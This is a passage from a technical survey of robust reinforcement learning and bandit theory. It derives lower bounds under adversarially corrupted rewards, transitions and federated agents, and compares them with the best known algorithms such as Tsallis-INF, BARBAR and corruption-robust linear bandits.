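The worst case is p = ε. With ε = 0.01 and 10,000 entries, arm 1 appears about 100 times. It always gives 1 in the clean instance and always 0 in the attacked one, where the adversary replaces all its rewards. The learner's loss is then 1/2, half the reward range, even though 99 per cent of the data concern arm 2, the better arm.

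This resembles the attack on bandit algorithms with low regret, but here the data are fixed, so arm 1 is rare whatever the learner does. An online learner could pull both arms equally often, and an adversary limited to corrupting 1 per cent of all rewards could then fake at most 2 per cent of the rewards from arm 1. With fixed data, the learner can guard against the attack only by not relying on the rewards recorded for arm 1, and it then loses 1/2 if the data are clean.

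### Hiding where an action leads

An adversary can also corrupt the transitions between states. In *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024), the learner interacts with the process for T episodes. It knows the rewards, which add up to at most 1 per episode, but must learn the transition probabilities. The adversary sees the current state and action, then changes the distribution of the next state.

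The adversary has a separate budget of C for each of the H stages, or time steps, of an episode. A change uses an amount of this budget equal to the largest relative change in the probability of any possible next state. For example, raising a probability from 1/4 to 3/4 uses 2 units. The adversary cannot send the learner to a state that was impossible before the change.

The hard instance has four states and d actions.

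| State | What happens there |
|---|---|
| x₀, the start | Every action leads to x₁ with probability 1/H and otherwise back to x₀ |
| x₁, the choice | The best action leads to x₂ with probability 3/4, every other action with probability 1/4; otherwise the learner goes to x₃ |
| x₂, the goal | The learner stays there and gets a reward of 1 at the end of the episode |
| x₃, the dead end | The learner stays there and gets nothing |

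In the proof, the best action at x₁ is drawn independently at random for each stage. Visiting x₁ at stage 3 therefore gives the learner no information about the best action there at stage 4. The learner faces a separate bandit problem with d arms at each stage, and a wrong choice incurs a loss of 1/2.

To hide the best action, the adversary uses an auxiliary transition law under which every action at x₁ leads to x₂ with probability 1/4.

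1. Whenever the learner takes the best action at x₁, the adversary replaces the true law with the auxiliary one. This triples the probability of x₃, so it costs 2.
2. A budget of C is enough for about C/2 such replacements at each stage. Until then, all d actions behave alike.
3. The learner therefore has to guess. During the first dC/2 visits to x₁ at a given stage, its expected regret is at least (d − 1)C/16.

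Because the budget counts changes in probabilities, each replacement uses exactly 2 units of it, whichever state the learner reaches next. The adversary therefore knows in advance how many replacements it can make, unlike in the coupling proofs, where the amount used depended on random rewards.

The published proof of step 3 contains a slip. It assumes that, under the auxiliary law, at least half of the actions receive fewer than C/2 of the dC/2 visits on average. If the learner divides its visits evenly, every action receives exactly C/2. The ranking argument from the noiseless bandit proofs avoids the problem. Ranking the actions by how soon each one has been taken C/2 times shows that the learner makes at least (d − 1)C/4 wrong choices on average before it can learn anything. At 1/2 each, these cost (d − 1)C/8, twice the published figure. (This takes C to be even; otherwise one has to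 round.)

### Learners that do not reach a stage often enough

The bound for one stage assumes dC/2 visits to x₁ at that stage. In a run of T episodes, the learner may reach x₁ less often, so it may not incur all of the regret in the bound.

The construction limits this problem by making arrivals at x₁ independent of what anyone does. Every action at x₀ has the same effect, and the adversary only corrupts moves out of x₁. For each stage from 2 to H − 1, the learner is therefore at x₁ with probability at least 1/(eH) in every episode, where e is about 2.72. A concentration inequality then shows that it makes at least dC/2 visits with probability 1 − δ if

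T > e·dCH + 2e²H² log(1/δ).

Ye and colleagues imagine that the run continues after episode T until each stage has had its dC/2 visits. This gives every stage its full regret bound. They then subtract whatever regret might fall after episode T. That amount is at most dC/4 per stage, since each visit costs at most 1/2, and it arises with probability at most δ. With δ = 1/32, adding up the stages gives a total expected regret of at least

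(H − 2)(d − 1)C/64.

Only H − 2 stages count because the learner cannot be at x₁ at the first stage, and an action at the last stage comes too late to matter.

For d = 10, H = 10 and C = 20, the learner must visit x₁ 100 times at each stage, and the condition requires about 10,600 episodes. The formula gives a regret of 22.5, and the ranking argument raises this to about 167. The bound holds even if the learner knows C.

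### Where the factor H comes from

Both bounds grow in proportion to H, but for different reasons. In the tree, each data entry the adversary changes counts once against its budget, while the learner repeats its mistake at every remaining step of every later episode. Online, the learner would see the reward of (s′, a′) each time it took that action, and the adversary would have to erase it each time. If that reward were always 1, the counting argument for K arms would give regret of order SA·C, without a factor of H. The factor of H would return if the budget counted corrupted episodes, because one unit could then erase a whole episode's rewards.

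In the four-state process, the regret in any episode is at most 1/2. The factor H comes from giving the adversary a budget of C at every stage, or up to HC in total. If the adversary had to divide a single budget of C among the stages, the same proof would give a lower bound of order dC.

A small change to the rewards shows how much regret an adversary can cause by hiding a transition. Suppose x₂ gave a reward of 1 at every remaining step instead of only at the end. A wrong action at stage 2 would then lose about H/2 in reward, but hiding the right action would still use 2 units of the corruption budget. An adversary that used its whole budget C at stage 2 could therefore force regret of order HdC. An adversary that could only alter rewards would have to use some of its budget for each reward it removed.

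In 2021, Zhang and colleagues reported that the best lower bound for online learning was of order Hε per episode, with no dependence on the dimension d. The bound of Ye and colleagues has a factor of d and is of order Hdε per episode when C = εT, although it is stated for a different measure of corruption and for rewards that add up to at most 1.

### Hidden transitions in existing data

Ye and colleagues also adapt the four-state process to a learner that has only existing data. Actions at x₁ now lead to the goal with probability 1/2 + η or 1/2 − η. The data collector nearly always took one action there. The best action is among the d − 1 others, which were rarely tried, and the adversary hides it every time it appears in the data.

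Suppose there are 11 actions, 10 stages and 100,000 episodes, and that the rarely tried actions together make up 10 per cent of the choices. The best action then appears at x₁ at most about 100 times per stage. With η = 0.1, hiding it takes 0.5 units of corruption each time, so a budget of roughly 50 per stage is enough. The learner can only guess among ten actions, and its policy loses about 0.10 per episode. If ten times as many episodes were collected in the same way, the attack would need ten times the budget.

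The general bound is of order C/(T × coverage), where the coverage coefficient measures how well the data separate the possible transition models. In this construction, coverage is roughly the share of episodes in which a given rare action appears at x₁ at a given stage. The bound has no separate factor of H, but coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/H because the learner reaches x₁ at a given stage in only about one episode in H.

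### Larger state spaces

When there are too many states to list, a learner has to generalise from the states it has seen. In a linear MDP, for example, the mean reward and transition probabilities of each state–action pair are linear in d known features of that pair. A tabular MDP with SA pairs is a special case with d = SA, so Zhang and colleagues state the tree bound as order Hdε. The bound also applies to any wider class of models that contains the tree.

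Two 2023 papers by Ye and co-authors cover general function classes, one for online learning and the other for learning from existing data. According to Ye and co-authors, the corruption terms in their guarantees match the known lower bounds. The algorithms in both papers use regression to estimate the value of states and actions. The 2024 paper's method instead estimates the transition probabilities, so its lower bound corrupts transitions. For both approaches, the hard instances can be small tabular problems, because allowing more complicated models cannot make the worst case easier.

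### Contaminated rewards in Q-learning

Q-learning is a standard algorithm for processes that never restart. It estimates Q*(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which therefore takes the place of H.

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, study this problem under Huber contamination of the rewards. They assume only that the means are bounded and the variance is at most σ². Their lower bound says that for any estimator there is an instance in which, with probability at least 1/4, the largest error in Q* is at least of order

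σ√ε/(1 − γ).

The proof uses two MDPs with different optimal values and chooses contaminating distributions so that the observed rewards have the same distribution in both. An MDP with one state and one action is enough to show this. If its mean reward is μ, then Q* = μ/(1 − γ). The overlap argument for rewards with bounded variance shows that contamination can hide a difference of 2σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)) between two mean rewards, so it can hide a difference of 2σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε))/(1 − γ) between the optimal values.

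In the earlier example with σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the hidden means were about 0.1 and −0.1. With γ = 0.99, the corresponding values of Q* are about 10 and −10. An estimator given the same data in both cases has an error of at least 10 in one of them with probability at least 1/2, however much data it has. If rewards had to lie between 0 and 1, the two values could differ by only about 1.

The bound holds even if the learner observes every state–action pair at every step. Unlike the tree bound, it does not grow with the number of pairs. The fake rewards are chosen at random, so the adversary cannot concentrate them on a rarely visited state.

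Noise is essential here. If each pair's true reward never varied, more than half of its observations would eventually equal that reward, because ε is below 1/2. Maity and Mitra point out that the median would then recover the reward exactly. The noiseless erasure proofs don't conflict with this, because their adversary can replace every reward from the good arm until its budget runs out.

### When whole agents are corrupt

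In federated learning, many agents collect data separately and send reports to a central server. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) considers N agents that each draw T samples from the same MDP. Some agents are adversarial and can report anything. For the lower bound, each agent is independently adversarial with probability ε.

The process again has one state and one action. Rewards are normal with standard deviation R̄, and the mean is μ₁ in one instance and μ₂ in the other. Each agent sends all T of its rewards to the server.

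1. Treat an agent's whole list of T rewards as one observation. The KL divergence between the two possible laws of an honest list is T(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2R̄²).
2. Choose the means so that the total variation distance between these laws is exactly ε/(1 − ε). By the overlap lemma, adversarial agents can then send fake lists that make every report follow the same law in both instances.
3. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence in step 1, which is √T·|μ₁ − μ₂|/(2R̄). The means must therefore differ by at least 2εR̄/√T.
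4. Since Q* = μ/(1 − γ), the two optimal values differ by at least 2εR̄/((1 − γ)√T).

Any estimate must miss one of the two values by at least half of this separation. Maity and Mitra use the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality to show that an error this large has probability at least 1/4 in at least one of the instances. The basic two-instance inequality improves this bound to 1/2 because the server's data have the same distribution in both instances.

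For ε = 0.1, R̄ = 1, γ = 0.99 and T = 10,000, the separation is at least 0.2. The exact formula for normal distributions gives a larger value, about 0.28, because Pinsker's inequality is slightly loose.

This bias shrinks as T grows, unlike the bias in Q-learning. An honest agent's average has a standard deviation of R̄/√T, so a fake list has to stay close to the truth to be plausible. If the adversary contaminated individual rewards instead, the hidden difference in means would be about 2.5εR̄ for small ε, regardless of T. Adding more honest and adversarial agents in the same proportion doesn't reduce the bias. Averaging over N agents reduces the random error to order R̄/√(NT), which falls below the bias once N exceeds about 1/ε², or 100 agents in this example.

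The number of adversarial agents is random in this proof. As with contaminated rewards, a fixed limit on this number, somewhat above its average, would hardly change the result when there are many agents.

In an appendix, Maity and Mitra add a second action to account for rare visits. Agents take the informative action with probability λ at each step, and the other action has the same reward distribution in both instances. Only about λT of an agent's samples are informative, so the separation that corruption can hide grows to order εR̄/((1 − γ)√(λT)). This separation is ten times as large at λ = 0.01 as at λ = 1. In the tree, by contrast, making a pair 100 times rarer lets the adversary hide a reward 100 times as large, up to the limit of 1, because the adversary can choose which entries to change.

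### Estimation error, policy loss and regret

The lower bounds in this section measure three different things.

| Construction | What the adversary corrupts | What the bound measures | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | A share ε of the data entries | Loss of the returned policy | HSAε |
| Four states, online | Transitions, up to C per stage | Total regret | HdC |
| Four states, existing data | Transitions, up to C per stage | Loss of the returned policy | C/(T × coverage) |
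| Q-learning | Each reward with probability ε | Error in Q* | σ√ε/(1 − γ) |
| Federated Q-learning | Each agent with probability ε | Error in Q* | εR̄/((1 − γ)√T) |

A learner can estimate Q* badly without losing any reward. In a process with one state and one action, it has no decision to make, so its regret is zero however bad its estimate is.

A proof can turn the error into a loss by adding a second action with a known reward halfway between the two hidden means, as in the bandit proofs for contaminated rewards. In the Q-learning example, a wrong decision reduces the reward by about 0.1 per step, or 10 in discounted total. The learner is wrong with probability at least 1/2 in one of the two instances, so its expected loss there is at least 5. With the federated numbers, a wrong decision reduces the reward by at least 0.001 per step, and the expected loss is at least 0.05.

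The loss of a returned policy also differs from regret. If the learner in the tree example uses its policy for 1,000 episodes without looking at the rewards, it loses 1.26 per episode, or 1,260 in total. But if it can observe new rewards and explore, it can return to (s′, a′) any number of times, and the adversary needs additional corruption for each visit it hides.

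## Comparing the lower bounds with the best known algorithms

A lower bound is tight if some algorithm's regret exceeds it by no more than a constant factor. Most papers on corrupted rewards also allow a logarithmic factor. By that standard, the main lower bounds for bandits are tight, with one clear exception in generalised linear bandits.

The table compares only the corruption terms and leaves out constants and logarithms. As before, C is the count for a strong adversary and C∞ is the count for a weak one.

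| Problem | Lower bound | Best upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| K arms, strong adversary, known budget | KC | KC |
| K arms, strong adversary, unknown budget, regret √(KT) on clean data | Linear regret once C reaches √(T/K) | KC² |
| K arms, weak adversary, true rewards | C∞ | C∞ |
| K arms with gap Δ, weak adversary, reported rewards | √(KC∞/Δ) | √(KC∞/Δ) |
| Linear bandit, strong adversary | dC | dC |
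| Linear bandit, weak adversary | √d·C∞ | √d·C∞ |
| Generalised linear bandit, strong adversary | dC | κdC |

### Strong adversary, known budget

The algorithm that matches the erasure bound of order KC is a version of arm elimination. Wang and colleagues pull all remaining arms in turn, and after N pulls of each they drop any arm whose average is below the highest average by more than twice

√(log(2KT/δ)/N) + C/N,

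where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The first term covers noise and the second covers corruption.

The algorithm pulls an arm with gap Δ on the order of log T/Δ² + C/Δ times before eliminating it, so the total regret is on the order of Σ log T/Δ_i + KC.

Lykouris and colleagues had analysed a similar algorithm and obtained a corruption term of C/Δ per arm, which corresponds to C/Δ² pulls. For C = 100 and Δ = 0.1, this means 10,000 pulls and a regret of 1,000. The sharper count gives 1,000 pulls and a regret of 100. The extra factor of 1/Δ therefore came from the analysis, and the lower bound did not need to be improved.

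To match the worst-case bound √(KT) + KC, the learner stops eliminating arms once the remaining arms have gaps of at most about √(K log T/T). Playing these arms for the rest of the run adds at most √(KT log T) regret. If the learner stops eliminating arms after T/K pulls of each, the regret guarantee becomes √(KT(log T + C)), which grows only as the square root of C. This is consistent with the lower bound because √(KTC) is at least KC whenever T ≥ KC.

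### Strong adversary, unknown budget

A learner that doesn't know C cannot set the width of its confidence intervals correctly. Wang and colleagues divide the run into phases, each twice as long as the one before. In each phase they guard against half as much corruption as in the previous one, and use only the rewards from that phase. The following rough calculation explains why the regret is of order C² for a fixed number of arms.

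1. The assumed corruption times the length of the phase stays near T. The assumed corruption therefore first falls below C in a phase of about T/C rounds.
2. In that phase, C units of corruption can move an arm's average by about C/(T/C) = C²/T.
3. This may eliminate the best arm, but some arm that is worse by only about C²/T survives, apart from the usual allowance for noise.
4. Playing that arm for the rest of the run costs at most about C².

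With T = 1,000,000 and C = 100, the phase has about 10,000 rounds, the averages move by about 0.01, and the regret is about 10,000.

The full guarantee is of order √(KT) + KC². The exponent trade-off shows that 2 is the smallest possible exponent of C for an algorithm with √T regret on clean data, but the proof uses only two arms, so it doesn't account for the factor K. Wang and colleagues justify the factor by comparing their guarantee with the KC lower bound, but that bound is linear in C and so provides little evidence about a term in C². The low-regret argument for many arms is more informative, because it forces linear regret at a corruption level of order √(T/K), where KC² reaches T.

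A simpler algorithm, which runs the known-budget algorithm as if C were √(T/K), has as good a guarantee as the phased algorithm. If the true C is at most √(T/K), its regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithms, because K√(T/K) = √(KT). If C is larger, KC² exceeds T, so the phased algorithm's guarantee is trivial too. The phases may make the algorithm degrade more gradually in practice, but the worst-case bound doesn't show this.

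Tolerating more corruption requires more regret on clean data. Wang and colleagues also run about log₂ T copies of a known-budget algorithm, with assumed budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and use a second bandit algorithm to choose which copy to follow. One version has regret of order √(KC)·T^(2/3). For fixed K and T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 10,000 when C = 1, compared with about 1,000 for the phased algorithm. When C = 1,000, it is about 316,000, while the phased algorithm's guarantee has reached T.

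### Weak adversary and the missing factor K

The learner can dilute a weak adversary's corruption by randomizing its choices. BARBAR, an algorithm by Gupta and colleagues, works in epochs and never discards an arm permanently. In each epoch, it pulls the arms in random order, with fewer pulls for arms that looked worse in the previous epoch.

Suppose an epoch has N rounds and an arm is pulled in a randomly chosen fraction q of them. The adversary commits to its changes before the draw, so only about qC∞ units of corruption fall on the arm's qN pulls. This moves the arm's average by about C∞/N. A strong adversary could move it by C/(qN), which is much more for a rarely pulled arm.

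BARBAR's guarantee has a corruption term of order KC∞, although the lower bound is only of order C∞. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which the algorithm incurs this much regret. The best arm always gives 1 and the others 0, and the learner spends nearly all of each epoch on the best arm. The adversary then reports 0 for that arm throughout one epoch of about C∞ rounds. All the arms look the same, so in the next epoch the learner pulls each arm about as often as it would have pulled the best one. That epoch is about K times as long as it would be without the corruption, and the K − 1 worse arms each get on the order of C∞ pulls.

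This lower bound applies to BARBAR, not to every algorithm. Gupta and colleagues removed the factor K when the learner knows the corruption level, the smallest gap or the best arm's mean, but left the general case open.

Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, remove it by fixing the length of each epoch in advance. The arm that looked best in the previous epoch gets all the pulls that the others don't need. To erase the best arm for a whole epoch, an adversary must now corrupt a long epoch, and the next one is at most 14/3 times as long. The damage is therefore a constant multiple of C∞. The extra pulls could go to the wrong arm, so Hu and Chen lower the permitted probability of error from one epoch to the next. The resulting regret is of order C∞ + Σ log² T/Δ_i, plus a term that doesn't depend on T.

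Hu and Chen say that this resolves the open problem. But in their own comparison, they credit an earlier algorithm, Tsallis-INF, with regret of order C∞ + Σ log T/Δ_i, which has the same corruption term and one fewer logarithm. The new algorithm's advantages are that it needs no numerical optimisation in each round and adapts easily to settings where several learners work in parallel.

### The separation in linear bandits

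The strong and weak rates differ by a factor of √d in linear bandits with d features, and by a factor of K in ordinary bandits with a known budget. Liu and colleagues prove that the optimal regret in linear bandits, up to logarithms, is d√T + dC against a strong adversary and d√T + √d·C∞ against a weak one. The lower bounds and an algorithm for the strong case already existed, but an algorithm for the weak case was missing.

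Their algorithm eliminates actions in phases. In a phase of m rounds, it draws every action independently from a G-optimal design, a distribution over the remaining actions that minimizes the largest uncertainty about any of them. Let G be the average of aaᵀ under this distribution, where a is an action's feature vector. Then aᵀG⁻¹a ≤ d for every remaining action.

At the end of the phase, the learner estimates the value of each action by regression. If the adversary changes the reward of the played action a_t by c_t, the estimate for action a moves by

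(1/m) · aᵀG⁻¹a_t · c_t.

How large this can be depends on when the adversary acts.

- A strong adversary can wait for an action a_t that makes aᵀG⁻¹a_t as large as possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this factor is at most √d · √d = d, so the total error is at most dC/m.
- A weak adversary acts before the draw, so the average size of the factor is what matters. Its mean square is aᵀG⁻¹a ≤ d, so its average size is at most √d. The total error is about √d·C∞/m.

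The separation therefore comes from drawing the action independently in each round. Earlier elimination algorithms also used optimal designs, but they used the design to fix how many times each action is pulled. This makes the schedule predictable, and the regret is again of order dC∞.

The same calculation explains why the factor is K for ordinary bandits. If the K arms are the coordinate directions and each is drawn with probability 1/K, then aᵀG⁻¹a_t is K when the learner draws arm a and 0 otherwise. Its maximum is K but its average is 1, so a strong adversary gains a factor of K. In a general linear bandit, pulling one action also gives information about others, so corrupting one action also affects the estimates for the others. This helps the weak adversary and shrinks the ratio between the two rates from d to √d.

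Liu and colleagues also studied a version in which the true rewards can change from round to round. Their regret bound against a strong adversary was √(d³T) + dC, whose first term is larger by a factor of √d than without corruption. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* reduces the bound to d√T + dC. Strong corruption is hard to handle here because algorithms for changing rewards usually divide each observed reward by the probability of choosing that action. A strong adversary can limit its corruption to rounds in which the algorithm chose an unlikely action, where the division magnifies each change.

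### A loss of order C and a bound of order √C

Lykouris and colleagues prove that regret can reach order C∞. Zimmert and Seldin (2018) seem to contradict this in *Tsallis-INF*, where they prove that their algorithm's corruption term is only of order √C∞ for fixed gaps, up to a logarithmic factor. Both results assume that the true rewards follow fixed distributions and that the adversary is weak, and both measure regret on reported rewards.

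The algorithm estimates each arm's total loss, where loss is 1 minus reward, and plays each arm with a probability that falls as the inverse square of its estimated loss. After t rounds, it plays an arm with gap Δ with probability roughly 1/(Δ²t). Summing over T rounds gives about (log T)/Δ² pulls, the number that the classical lower bound requires.

The regret bound follows from two inequalities. Let P be the expected regret on true rewards, R the pseudo-regret on reported rewards, and U = Σ log T/Δ_i, the usual regret without corruption.

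1. An analysis that holds for any sequence of rewards gives R of at most order √(PU), apart from smaller terms.
2. Corruption can change the learner's total reward and the best arm's total reward by at most C∞ each, so R ≥ P − 2C∞.
3. Together, P − 2C∞ is at most of order √(PU). Solving for P gives regret on true rewards of order U + C∞.
4. Putting this back into the first inequality gives regret on reported rewards of order U + √(UC∞).

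*Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits*, a 2019 blog post, gives the short version of this argument for C∞ = 0. It calls the result truly surprising because the algorithm doesn't explicitly use the fact that the rewards are random.

The results are consistent because R is an average, while the theorem by Lykouris and colleagues bounds only the probability of a run with high regret. Negative regret in other runs can offset the high regret. Tsallis-INF satisfies the theorem's condition on clean data, so at some corruption levels it must have regret of order C∞ with constant probability. Its average regret can still be of order √C∞ or even negative.

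### Why the 2C∞ conversion does not carry lower bounds across

The order-C∞ lower bound for true rewards does not carry over to reported rewards, even though pseudo-regret on the two differs by at most 2C∞. An attack by Gupta and colleagues is a simple example. One arm always gives 1 and the other always gives 0. In each of the first 1,000 rounds, the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2, which uses 500 units of corruption on average. Both arms then look like fair coins. A learner that picks between them at random has the following expected regret.

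| Rewards that count | Expected regret |
|---|---|
| True rewards in all 1,000 rounds | 500 |
| Rewards in the rounds without a swap | 250 |
| Reported rewards in all 1,000 rounds | 0 |

In the rounds with a swap, the learner's reported rewards total 250 more than the good arm's, because the good arm's reported reward is 0 in those rounds. This gain cancels the 250 the learner loses in the other rounds. Gupta and colleagues prefer measures that exclude such gains.

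Here the conversion only shows that regret on reported rewards is at least 500 − 1,000 = −500, which is useless as a lower bound. A positive lower bound would require a true-reward bound above 2C∞, but the weak attacks in these proofs force at most about C∞. The conversion is useful for upper bounds. Adding 2C∞ to a bound of order U + √(UC∞) gives a true-reward bound of order U + C∞, which has the best possible dependence on C∞.

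### Shrinking the gap instead of hiding it

*On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) shows that the square-root term is also unavoidable. A bound on average reported regret needs an attack that never gives the learner negative regret in any round, so Ito's adversary shrinks the gap but keeps the same arm best throughout. With K arms and a true gap of Δ, the attack works as follows.

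1. For the first C∞/Δ rounds, the adversary shrinks the gap to Δ′ = √(KΔ/C∞). This takes at most Δ per round, or C∞ in total.
2. Telling arms apart at a gap of Δ′ takes on the order of K/Δ′² rounds, which is exactly C∞/Δ. The learner therefore makes wrong pulls in a constant fraction of these rounds.
3. Each wrong pull costs Δ′ on reported rewards, so the regret is of order K/Δ′ = √(KC∞/Δ).
4. After the attack, the same arm is still best, so later rounds cannot reduce the regret.

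The attack requires C∞ to be at least K/Δ and the run to last at least C∞/Δ rounds. Ito counts changes in the arms' means as corruption. Capping the realised changes in every run instead would require a safety margin like those in the coupling proofs.

On true rewards, each wrong pull still adds Δ to the regret, so the same attack causes regret of order Δ × C∞/Δ = C∞. With K = 10, Δ = 0.1 and C∞ = 1,000, the attack lasts 10,000 rounds and shrinks the reported gap to about 0.032. Up to the same constant factor, the regret is 316 on reported rewards and 1,000 on true rewards. So √C∞ and C∞ can result from measuring the same learner's mistakes on reported and true rewards, respectively.

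Zhao and Tan use a similar attack in linear bandits. Their adversary shrinks the smallest gap to the order of 1/√T for T rounds, again without changing which action is best.

Ito's lower bound for K arms is below the Tsallis-INF guarantee by a factor of √(log T). Masoudian and Seldin narrow the difference in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (2021). When all the gaps equal Δ, their analysis replaces log T in the corruption term with about log(ΔT/C∞), which is constant when C∞ is a fixed fraction of ΔT. Ito conjectures that the Tsallis-INF bound is tight for learners with low regret on every clean instance, and that the lower bound can be improved for them.

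In prediction with expert advice, where the learner sees the rewards of all N options after each choice, the best known algorithms match the lower bounds. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir et al., 2020) proves that the best possible regret on true rewards is of order log N/Δ + C∞. For reported rewards, Ito proves that it is of order log N/Δ + √(C∞ log N/Δ). A variant of the multiplicative weights algorithm achieves the optimal rate in each case, so neither the learner nor the feedback can explain the difference between C∞ and √C∞.

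For Markov decision processes with unknown transitions, *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves an upper bound of the same form, U + √(UC), plus a term that grows only as log² T. U is H²S⁴A log² T/Δ_min, for H steps, S states, A actions and smallest gap Δ_min. The factor S⁴ leaves far more room for improvement than the logarithms in the bandit bounds.

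None of these square-root guarantees extends to a strong adversary. Tsallis-INF divides each observed loss by the probability of drawing that arm, so it has the weakness described above for linear bandits. Its analysis also assumes that the reported rewards don't depend on which arm the learner draws.

### The curvature factor in generalised linear bandits

For generalised linear bandits, the upper and lower bounds differ by more than a logarithmic factor. Kim and colleagues prove a minimax lower bound of order dC by coupling noisy rewards, while their algorithm's corruption term is of order d(1 + κ)C. Here κ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the function that turns a weighted sum of features into a mean reward. The logistic curve's slope is small where the probability is close to 0 or 1, so κ is about 150 if the weighted sums range from −5 to 5.

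A flat curve does not obviously help the adversary. The adversary's budget and the learner's regret both depend on mean rewards after the function is applied, so hiding a difference of Δ still uses Δ of the budget per pull. In the dueling bandits of Di and colleagues, by contrast, a small slope does reduce the budget the adversary needs.

Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound of order κC, but only for their own algorithm. Their example has two arms, one that succeeds with probability 1/2 and one with a probability of order 1/κ.

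1. The algorithm starts out uncertain about the second arm and is optimistic, so it pulls that arm.
2. The adversary changes each of the arm's rare successes to 0. This costs about 1/κ per pull on average, so the budget lasts for about κC pulls.
3. The failures lower the algorithm's estimate for the arm and move it to a flatter part of the curve, where the algorithm gives each new observation less weight as evidence.
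4. The confidence set therefore shrinks so slowly that it still includes the possibility that the second arm is better. The algorithm keeps pulling it and loses at least 1/4 each time.

In the logistic example with κ of about 150, the second arm succeeds with probability 0.0067. With C = 10, the adversary can erase that arm's successes for about 1,500 pulls on average. If the algorithm chose the arm for all of those pulls, its regret would be about 740.

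The example does not show that κ is unavoidable, because the adversary's reports are nearly true. The second arm is bad, and a long run of failures is good evidence of that. An ordinary two-armed learner with the widened intervals of Wang and colleagues would drop the arm after on the order of C + log T pulls, so its regret would not grow with κ. But that method ignores the features, so in general its corruption term would grow with the number of arms instead of d.

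The two-arm example cannot prove that κ is necessary, because that would require a set of instances that stays hard for every algorithm. Proving κ unnecessary would require an algorithm that still learns from failures where the curve is flat. Kim and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can achieve a corruption term of order dC.
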